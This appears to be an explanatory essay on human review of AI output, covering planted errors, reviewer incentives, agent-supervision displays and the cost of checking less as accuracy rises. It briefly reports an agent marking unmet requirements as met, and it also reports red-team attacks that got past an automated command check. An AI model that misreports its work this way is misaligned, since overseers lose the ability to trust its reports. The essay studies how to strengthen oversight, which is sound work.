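If people miss errors because errors are rare, an employer can plant extra ones. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces this idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection. In 2000, US airports were about to adopt a version called Threat Image Projection, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or other threat to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries now require it.

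The wide use of projected images at airports doesn't show that they help screeners find more real weapons, which are too rare to count easily. The clearest evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in which people reliably missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra searches with known targets and gave feedback after each one. The benefit seems to have come from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback. The eye-tracking results suggest that people's attention shifted towards objects resembling the planted targets, so planted targets probably have to look like the real ones. Some of the images used at airports are unrealistic, with visible flaws or implausible scenes. With AI output, planting wrong names in letters might teach reviewers to check names without helping them catch invented citations.

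Planting errors takes time and may also cause false alarms. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the employer wants to raise that to 10%, it has to add 1,000 planted errors to every 10,000 outputs, which gives checkers 10% more to read. If checkers then flag doubtful cases as readily as they would at a real 10% error rate, they catch twice as many real errors but raise more false alarms, as in the earlier signal-detection example. Even without counting the extra reading, this is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 34 times as much harm as a false alarm.

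An alternative to inserting test cases is to add a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Test cases may still be the better choice, since a second reader doubles the work. The evidence on second readers is also mixed. In the experiments described earlier, Wolfe and colleagues found no benefit from two people searching together, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets. It also cites an experiment in which misses fell when different people looked for different kinds of target. Reviewers of an AI-drafted report could divide the work in the same way, with one checking only the figures and another only the citations.

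Planted errors also let an employer estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches, because the employer knows how many were planted. But the estimate for one person is unreliable unless many errors are planted. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, an estimate based on 20 planted errors could easily be off by 18 percentage points. With 200, that falls to about 6. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling data over time and using a large, representative library of threats.

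Researchers have also used airport data of this kind to test whether screeners tire. Breaks help people with tasks like screening, and the EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, describes a study in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on.

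A planted error must be harmless if people miss it. In its study of permission prompts, Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so nothing ran when they approved the dangerous command. A wrong dose planted in a medical note is riskier, because somebody has to remove it if the doctor signs the note. Deliberately making a system less reliable some of the time kept people alert in the flight simulator, but each error this adds could also do harm if missed. Planting errors may also lower trust in the system's correct output, as stating a lower accuracy did in the face-recognition experiment by Kokje and colleagues.

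In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that banks deliberately add errors to AI output and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests rotating reviewers and naming a weekly "AI skeptic". The ideas are sensible, but the article reports no tests of them.

### Paying people to find planted errors

A bonus for every correct output has to grow as errors become rare, because most of it pays for outputs that were right anyway. Yin and colleagues propose forcing the AI to give a wrong answer in a small share of outputs, ρ, and paying a bonus b only when the worker corrects one of these. The worker can't tell which outputs they are without checking. If a check costs the worker c and catches a share d of errors, checking is worthwhile when

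b ≥ c / (ρ × d).

The bonus needed for each planted error caught doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. If a check costs $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs, a $25 bonus is enough to make checking worthwhile. A worker who checks everything earns it on 4% of outputs, so the employer pays an average of $1 per output. Paying a bonus for every correct output instead would cost about $125 per output at a 1% error rate.

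Companies that pay people to label data have long mixed in questions with known answers, but these don't by themselves show whether workers are checking an AI's answers. If the AI answers a known question correctly, a worker who never checks will get it right too. The employer has to make the AI give wrong answers on purpose or choose questions it is known to fail.

The scheme fixes the incentive, but rare errors are still expensive to find. In the example, 95 of every 100 outputs are real work, so the employer pays about $1.05 for each real output. Each error caught costs about $132 if 1% of the real outputs are wrong, and about $1,300 if 0.1% are. With a bonus for every correct output instead, each error caught at the 1% rate costs about $15,600.

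Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make the planted errors. The employer can alter the AI's answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes, or it can reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past. But people correct only the mistakes they notice, so a collection of these will have too few of the subtle errors that reviewers most need to practise on.

The scheme has been tried only on simulated workers, who responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes. It cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. Real workers may not believe the announced share of planted errors, and people who dislike risk would want more than $25 when the bonus is rarely paid. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect, which is some evidence that rewards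 affect real people too.

### Making people answerable for the check

People may also check less because nobody will ask them whether they did. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants. Each participant read the facts of an office task, then reviewed AI-written material that got one or more of them wrong. In the first experiment, half the participants had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others had to make only a basic check, and no manager would review the result. The later experiments used similar instructions.

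The third column of the table shows how much the stricter instructions raised people's sense of accountability, on a seven-point scale. The last column shows how much more complacency people reported for each one-point decrease in their sense of accountability.

| AI-written material | Error | Rise in felt accountability | Extra complacency per point less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts for a shop | Wrong opening hours; wrong shipping offer | 0.44 | 0.30 |
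| Summary of customer reviews | Praise for colours that no review mentioned | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| Email for a car dealer | Online-only offer extended to the showroom | 2.76 | 0.29 |
| Refund request | Missing charger left out | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Clinic schedule | Doctor's break left out | 2.38 | 0.14 |
| Warranty decision | Fault blamed on the customer's power supply | 0.82 | 0.32 |

People who felt less accountable reported more complacency every time, including the 160 retail workers in the second experiment. More complacent people also made worse decisions. In the first experiment, each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the two wrong posts by about 75% and 60%, but made no significant difference to the odds of accepting the two correct ones. So the less complacent participants do not seem to have simply rejected more posts overall.

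This evidence for the remedy is weaker than it looks. The main analyses relate how accountable people felt to how complacent they said they were, rather than comparing the two groups that received different instructions. A conscientious person may feel accountable and check carefully whatever the instructions say. Le and Kunz don't report how many people in each group accepted the wrong output. Once they controlled for complacency, felt accountability had no significant link with whether people accepted it.

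The last three experiments were about working conditions. The link between feeling unaccountable and being complacent was strongest when people had a complicated procedure to follow and other urgent tasks to do. This fits the simulator finding that competing tasks make monitoring worse. In the clinic experiment, complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI, but only when they had read that their work depended on their team's work. Adding colleagues to a review may therefore make each person less careful.

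The warranty experiment varied what people would be judged on. Complacent people were more inclined to accept the wrong letter when they would be judged on whether they had followed the review procedure, but not when they would be judged on the result. Requiring somebody to sign off every output may therefore achieve little if they are judged only on whether they signed. But judging people by results has the same weakness as paying them by results, because someone who never checks a very accurate AI will still have good results nearly all the time. None of the six experiments varied the AI's accuracy, so they can't show how well accountability works as errors become rare.

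### Training and instructions

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Newer evidence is limited but slightly more hopeful. In a 2019 study by Banker and Khetani, cited by Le and Kunz, people followed a computer's recommendations of inferior products, and educating them reduced the problem. This doesn't contradict the review, because education can reduce a bias without preventing it. The result from shoppers also may not apply to someone reviewing their five-hundredth loan file.

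Training can help people who look at an error but don't recognise it. Schwaninger and Wales report that airport screeners got better at searching X-rayed luggage after computer-based training that adjusted its difficulty to each person. The equivalent for AI would be teaching reviewers what its mistakes look like, though this would not help reviewers who have stopped checking.

### Better displays

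Checking may also fail because the evidence is hard to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose AI agent uses a web browser for someone and shows a long record of its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right figure.

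The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process look tidy but doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step.

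For the third study, the researchers built a display around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
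| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small rise in correct judgements came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary record. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The time saved on catching errors is encouraging, but there were so few participants that the data are also compatible with no saving.

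The display may have caused some of the false confidence. It marked a requirement with a green tick if the agent had recorded it as met, even when it wasn't. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They had little reason to check less during the study, since they had agreed to spend an hour checking. A faster display might help more at work, where some participants said they would not make the same effort.

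A simpler change to a display is to add an undo button. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too quickly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which letting people correct their last response reduced the low-prevalence effect. An undo button might also help someone who approves a command by reflex and sees the problem a moment later.

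### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Agarwal and colleagues tested a design that asks people to check less. The AI decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest. This also makes errors more common in the cases people see, without anyone having to plant them.

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities against known answers, so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability for each one. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

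People did better than the AI when it gave a statement a 33% to 69% probability of being true. At 50%, where the AI's rating was no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as most uncertain, although spending less time did little damage to their own judgement.

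In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five ways of dividing the work. For comparison, the table also shows how accurate the AI was on its own. Statements the AI decided count as taking people no time.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
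| AI | 73.3% | none |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the work by confidence gave the best accuracy and took less than half the human time. Showing people the AI's probability for the doubtful statements added almost nothing. For every thousand statements, the best design made 16 fewer mistakes than the AI alone and took about five and a half hours of human work, or 21 minutes per mistake avoided.

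That gain shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming people would respond to a given probability as they had before. Working alone with web access, the model was right 86.4% of the time. Sending people the most doubtful 14% of statements would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points, while having people decide every statement with the model's help would lower it to 83.0%. The AI's true accuracy is probably higher, because the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined.

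The design misses confident errors because people don't check the outputs the AI is confident about. Suppose an AI reports 99% confidence in 900 outputs and 70% in another 100, and its accuracy roughly matches its confidence. It makes nine errors in the first group and 30 in the second. If people check only the second group and catch 80% of its errors, 15 errors escape, nine of them confident ones. About 36 would escape if people checked 100 outputs at random instead. But if the AI is right only 95% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, it makes 45 confident errors, and 51 errors escape in all. The review wouldn't show this, because the extra errors are all in outputs that nobody checks. Checking a random 100 of the confident outputs would help to reveal the problem, because the sample would contain about five errors instead of one.

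A good measure of confidence is therefore essential, but it can be hard to get. GPT-4o classified 73.3% of statements correctly when the researchers took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false", but only 67.5% when they asked it to state a probability. An agent that has carried out 50 steps has no single true-or-false answer to score. In the Magentic-UI study, a green tick was also a confident error whenever the agent recorded an unmet requirement as met.

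### Automated checks and what they leave to people

In the experiment where paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those. A typical tester reviewing the commands it allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. These figures don't count safe commands that the check blocks by mistake, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

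Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its automated check also returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. People also have to test the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples, and after Anthropic strengthened it in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

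Some decisions need a person because the right answer depends on what that person wants. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay less. Other participants changed their goal after seeing the first results. An automated check could point out the agent's assumptions, but only the user could say whether they were right.

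## What a gain in benchmark accuracy is worth when users check less

Suppose a new AI model scores 98% on a benchmark where the old one scored 95%. On the benchmark's questions, the raw error rate, e, has fallen from 5% to 2%. Someone deciding whether to pay for the upgrade needs to know how much it will save, which depends on

cost per output = cost of checking + e × (1 − d) × L,

where d is the catch rate and L is the loss from an escaped error. (This leaves out the cost of repairing the errors that the checker finds.) The benchmark measures only e. The rest depends on the user and the work, and a user may check less, and so catch a smaller share of errors, because e has fallen.

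Suppose, as before, that a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and that an escaped error costs the user $100. At 95% accuracy, the user checks everything and errors escape in 1% of outputs, so each output costs $2 for the check plus an average of $1 for errors, or $3 in total. At 98% accuracy, the error rate is below the 2.5% at which checking stops being worthwhile, so the user stops checking. Escaped errors double to 2% of outputs, which adds $1 per output, but the user saves $2 on checking, so the total cost per output falls to $2.

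This upgrade is worth $1 per output. Judged only by the benchmark, it might be valued at $3, because the model makes three fewer errors in every hundred outputs and each error costs $100. Judged only by the number of escaped errors, it would look like a failure.

### Why a well-informed user does not lose

If the user had kept checking after the upgrade, each output would have cost $2.40, which is 60 cents less than before. The user stopped checking because that saved another 40 cents. The same reasoning applies with other numbers. After an upgrade, users can always keep checking exactly as before, and with fewer errors this can't cost them more. They change what they do only if they expect to do even better. So better accuracy can't leave users worse off if they judge that accuracy correctly and bear the whole loss from errors.

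The envelope theorem, a standard result in economics, adds a way to calculate the gain. It applies to people who have already chosen the best response to their circumstances. If those circumstances change slightly, their costs change by the same amount as if they had not adjusted at all, because close to the best choice a small adjustment makes almost no difference. (The name comes from a graph. If each amount of checking has its own cost line, the user always follows the lowest one, and these lowest stretches form the "envelope".)

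When users check outputs, a small gain in accuracy saves only the cost of the errors they would have missed. The user in the example catches four out of five errors while checking, so a percentage point of accuracy is worth 20 cents per output. After the user stops checking, a point is worth the full $1. An upgrade from 95% to 98% is therefore worth $1 per output, with 50 cents from the first two and a half points, while the user still checks, and 50 cents from the last half point, after the user stops.

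A gain in accuracy is therefore worth most when it makes checking unnecessary. Going from 98% to 99% saves this user five times as much as going from 95% to 96%, although both gains remove one error per hundred outputs.

The argument assumes that the more accurate system makes fewer errors of the same kind. If the remaining errors did more than $250 of damage each, which could happen for the reasons given in the section on uncaught errors, even a fully informed user would pay more than with the old system. The comparison also depends on where the errors fall. Suppose all of the old system's errors fell in one recognisable tenth of its outputs. The user would check only that tenth, at an average cost of 20 cents per output, and escaped errors would cost another $1, for a total of $1.20. If the new system's errors could be anywhere, the user would check nothing and pay $2, so the less accurate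 system would be cheaper to use.

Agarwal and colleagues rule out such cases by using a stricter definition of a better AI, from the statistician David Blackwell. In their fact-checking model, an AI is better if its calibrated probabilities are more spread out, closer to 0 and 1, and so give more information about which statements are true. A system with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily meet this standard.

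Their experiment also gives some evidence that the benefit of a better AI can outweigh the loss from people's reduced effort. They estimated how often people classify a statement correctly at each probability the AI might show them. The resulting curve is convex (it bends upwards), so spreading the AI's probabilities further apart, which makes them more informative, raises people's average accuracy even though they put in less effort. However, these participants tended to trust their own judgement too much, and at least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining it badly with the AI's. The result may not hold for people who trust an AI too much.

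### When better accuracy does harm

Suppose that an escaped error does $300 of damage, but the user still bears only $100 of it. The user makes the same decisions as before, but the full cost is different.

| Accuracy | Does the user check? | Escaped errors | Cost to the user | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 1.0% | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| 97% | Yes | 0.6% | $2.60 | $3.80 |
| 98% | No | 2.0% | $2.00 | $6.00 |
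| 99% | No | 1.0% | $1.00 | $3.00 |

The upgrade from 95% to 98% raises the full cost from $5 to $6. If the user had kept checking, it would have lowered the cost to $3.20. The worst accuracy is just above 97.5%, where the user stops checking and the full cost jumps from about $3.50 to about $7.50. The cost then falls as accuracy rises, returning to $5 at about 98.3%, so a slightly larger upgrade would have done no harm. The upgrade to 98% does harm only if the full loss from an error is more than $200, which means other people must bear more of the loss than the user does.

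If the user had to pay the whole $300, checking would remain worthwhile up to an accuracy of about 99.2%, and the upgrade would save $1.80 per output. Badly designed pay causes the same problem inside a company, because an employee who stands to lose $100 from an error that costs the employer $300 will stop checking too early.

Users who overestimate a system's accuracy can lose money by not checking its output. Suppose an upgrade raises accuracy on a user's own work from 95% to 96%, but the advertised benchmark score is 98%. The user stops checking, and the cost per output rises from $3 to $4. If the user had known the accuracy was 96%, they would have kept checking, and the cost would have fallen to $2.80. Users can easily overestimate accuracy by this much, because a benchmark's questions may be easier than their work and its answer key may contain errors.

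An accuracy gain can also leave users worse off if they lose their skill at catching errors. Suppose that after a year without checking, a user can catch only 40% of errors, and then gets unfamiliar work on which the AI is still wrong 5% of the time. Each output on that work costs $5 whether or not the user checks it, up from $3 before the upgrade. The upgrade still saves money overall if less than a third of the work is like this. Users who foresee the problem can practise enough to keep their skill, so the harm falls mainly on those who don't, or on a profession whose skills no single user has reason to maintain.

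Finally, a user may know how often a system fails but be wrong about which cases it fails on. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

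In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. An AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for rejecting the suggestion. Halfway through the 150 objects, the AI's accuracy rose to 85% for some players. These players did better than those whose AI had not improved if the improved AI made no new errors, but worse if it made errors on objects it had previously got right.

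The payoffs in the game made this result likely. Players who knew exactly where the AI failed could earn 3.2 cents per object before the upgrade and 3.4 cents after it, so the upgrade could add at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting one of the new errors cost 16 cents. With a few thousand objects left to sort, players could have made several such mistakes while learning the new pattern and still come out ahead. The experiment is good evidence that an upgrade can hurt users while they adjust to it, but weak evidence that they would be better off without it.

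New errors seem to be common when developers retrain a model. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models performed better overall but got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the earlier ones had got right. Most commercial upgrades probably introduce fewer new errors, since few products start with only 200 examples.

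### Where the errors fall

A benchmark counts every error equally, but an error does more harm when nobody checks the output. If users catch 80% of the errors in outputs they check, removing one error from unchecked outputs prevents as much harm as removing five from checked ones. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about this idea, and concludes that the most accurate AI is not the best teammate.

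In one model of AI-assisted decisions, a user sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or does the task alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Doing the task alone subtracts 0.5 points, and in the main version the user then always gets it right. The user should therefore accept the AI's answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Below that threshold, the user ignores the answer, so its accuracy doesn't matter. A developer who trains an AI for overall accuracy may be improving it on cases that users will do themselves anyway.

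Bansal and colleagues retrained accurate models to maximise the user's expected payoff instead of accuracy. On the task of predicting deaths among hospital patients, retraining made the linear model 0.4 percentage points less accurate but raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. Across six datasets and two types of model, the expected payoff rose in ten of the twelve cases.

These gains are less impressive than they look. The expected payoff counts a right answer at 95% confidence for more than one at 80%, although a user who accepts either earns 1. In the hospital example, the payoff that users would actually have received fell from 0.800 to 0.765. This payoff fell in all eight cases that used real data and rose only on artificial data. A search of every possible linear model on simplified versions of the datasets found some with higher actual payoffs, but on real data the gains were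 below 0.01. The models were tested only on simulated users, who always responded rationally to the AI's stated confidence. The reasoning is sound, but these results don't show that a developer would help real users by giving up accuracy.

Knowing which of a system's answers are likely to be wrong can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a level of confidence. The researchers then calculated how many verdicts a hospital would have to send to human reviewers, starting with the least confident, to be reasonably sure that at least 76% of final verdicts were right.

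In the half of the cases used to set the confidence cut-offs, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%, a difference of a single case. But GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so a buyer can't use a system's accuracy to infer how well its confidence will flag errors.

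Both systems met the same target, but with review, an estimated 85.6% of final verdicts were right with Sonnet 5, compared with 82.8% with GPT-5.4. At $2 per review and $100 per error, Sonnet 5 would cost about $3 less per case, almost entirely because fewer final verdicts would be wrong. Both systems overshot the target, partly because Chatrath and colleagues built in a safety margin and partly because a system that states only a few confidence levels allows only a few cut-offs.

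This coarseness makes comparing review rates at any single reliability target unreliable. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest usable cut-off gave reliability 11 points above the target. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

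Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever system they were reviewing and however many errors they met. Nobody reviewed the verdicts in the study. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, about 80% of the final verdicts would be right with Sonnet 5, but only 75% with GPT-5.4, which would miss the target. Careless reviewing matters less when a system depends less on review.

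### When an average hides inconsistency

Users may also take a high average score to mean that a system is consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

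Chance alone would produce much of this drop. A model that fails at random 2% to 4% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 85% to 92% of the time. Given four tries, the five best models all succeeded at least once in every group of questions. They could do the tasks, but not reliably, so users have little idea which answers to check. Someone who has watched an AI read three invoices correctly may still conclude that it can read invoices, and stop checking them. That would be reasonable if the AI's errors all came from tasks it could never do, because the user could learn which tasks those were and check only them.

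The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so people who use AI only for text should see fewer such failures.

Inconsistency matters more when a task has many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the simplest case, in which an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent will finish a 69-step task less than half the time. At 99.5% per step, it would finish 71% of the time. A gain of half a point on a benchmark of single steps could therefore raise the success rate on the whole task by about 20 points. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, so the difference could be smaller.

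A list of tasks on which the system makes no errors would be more useful to someone deciding whether to stop checking. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) takes this approach by looking for the hardest benchmark on which a model scores 100%, using mathematics questions that range from single operations to high-school problems. Even with a perfect score on n questions, a model's true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level.

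The user in the running example, who should stop checking at an error rate of 2.5%, would need to see the AI answer about 120 questions without a mistake before stopping. If the full $300 loss counts, the error rate has to be below about 0.8%, which takes about 360 questions. The benchmarks in that paper have 100 to 274 questions each, so a perfect score on any one of them would not be enough to show an error rate below 0.8%.

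### When the check itself causes errors

The cost formula assumes that checkers only ever remove errors. They also overrule answers that were right, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did about 18 times for every eight errors they caught. If f is the share of right outputs that the checker wrongly changes, the cost per output becomes

cost of checking + [e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f] × L.

Checking makes the results worse, even if it takes no time or effort, when the checker changes too many right answers. For a checker who catches 80% of errors, the limit is 4.2% of right answers at 95% accuracy, 1.6% at 98%, and 0.16% at 99.8%. A checker who improved the old system's results can therefore make the new system's results worse while being just as careful.

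Agarwal and colleagues estimate that having people make every decision with GPT-5.6 Sol's help would lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points compared with using the model alone. If each error costs $100, involving people would add $3.40 to the cost of each statement, not counting their pay. In a case like this, if users respond to a better benchmark score by checking less, the results improve, and the upgrade is worth more than the reduction in the AI's own errors alone.

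But the AI has to beat the pair on the work in question, and comparing averages doesn't show that it does. People still did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the statements it was least sure about. The errors that checkers introduce may also do less harm than the ones they catch. Deleting a correct but unimportant sentence from a doctor's note, for example, does less harm than missing a wrong dose. If a wrongly changed output does a tenth as much harm as an escaped error, the limit at 98% accuracy rises from 1.6% to 16%.

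### What an evaluator would have to measure

To put a value on a higher score, an evaluator would have to measure what share of errors people catch at the error rate they meet in practice, after long use of the system. A short trial can be misleading even about whether the upgrade helps. In the $300 example, users might keep checking out of habit for some weeks, while the full cost per output fell from $5 to $3.20. A pilot study in that period would show a saving of $1.80 per output. Once users learned that the system was nearly always right and stopped checking, the cost would settle at $6, above the original $5.

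Measuring the catch rate at a realistic error rate takes many outputs. With 100 errors, an evaluator can estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within about ten percentage points. Collecting 100 errors takes 5,000 outputs if the system is wrong 2% of the time, and 100,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Planting extra errors is quicker, but the evaluator would be measuring how well people check a less accurate system. To avoid that, the evaluator would have to make planted errors much rarer than real ones and spread them over many users.

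It is easier to measure the escaped-error rate directly, by having experts audit a random sample of the outputs that users have approved. To distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% fairly reliably, they would need about 2,300 outputs from before the upgrade and another 2,300 from several months after. If they also audit outputs that nobody has checked yet, they can tell whether a change in the rate came from the system or from its users. The experts will miss some errors too, but this matters less when comparing two rates, unless the new system's errors are harder to spot.

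The evaluator also needs to know how long people spend checking, how often they change right answers, and how much harm the errors they miss do to everyone affected. Chatrath and colleagues likewise call for future evaluations to measure reviewers' accuracy and speed instead of assuming them. They report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still meet the target. Sonnet 5 needs reviewers who are right at least 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 needs 80.5%. A hospital can compare those figures with the accuracy of its own staff.

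A developer could publish a similar figure with each upgrade. In the $300 example, suppose users still spend $2 checking each output but do it less carefully. The 98% system is then better than the old one only if users catch at least half of the new system's errors.
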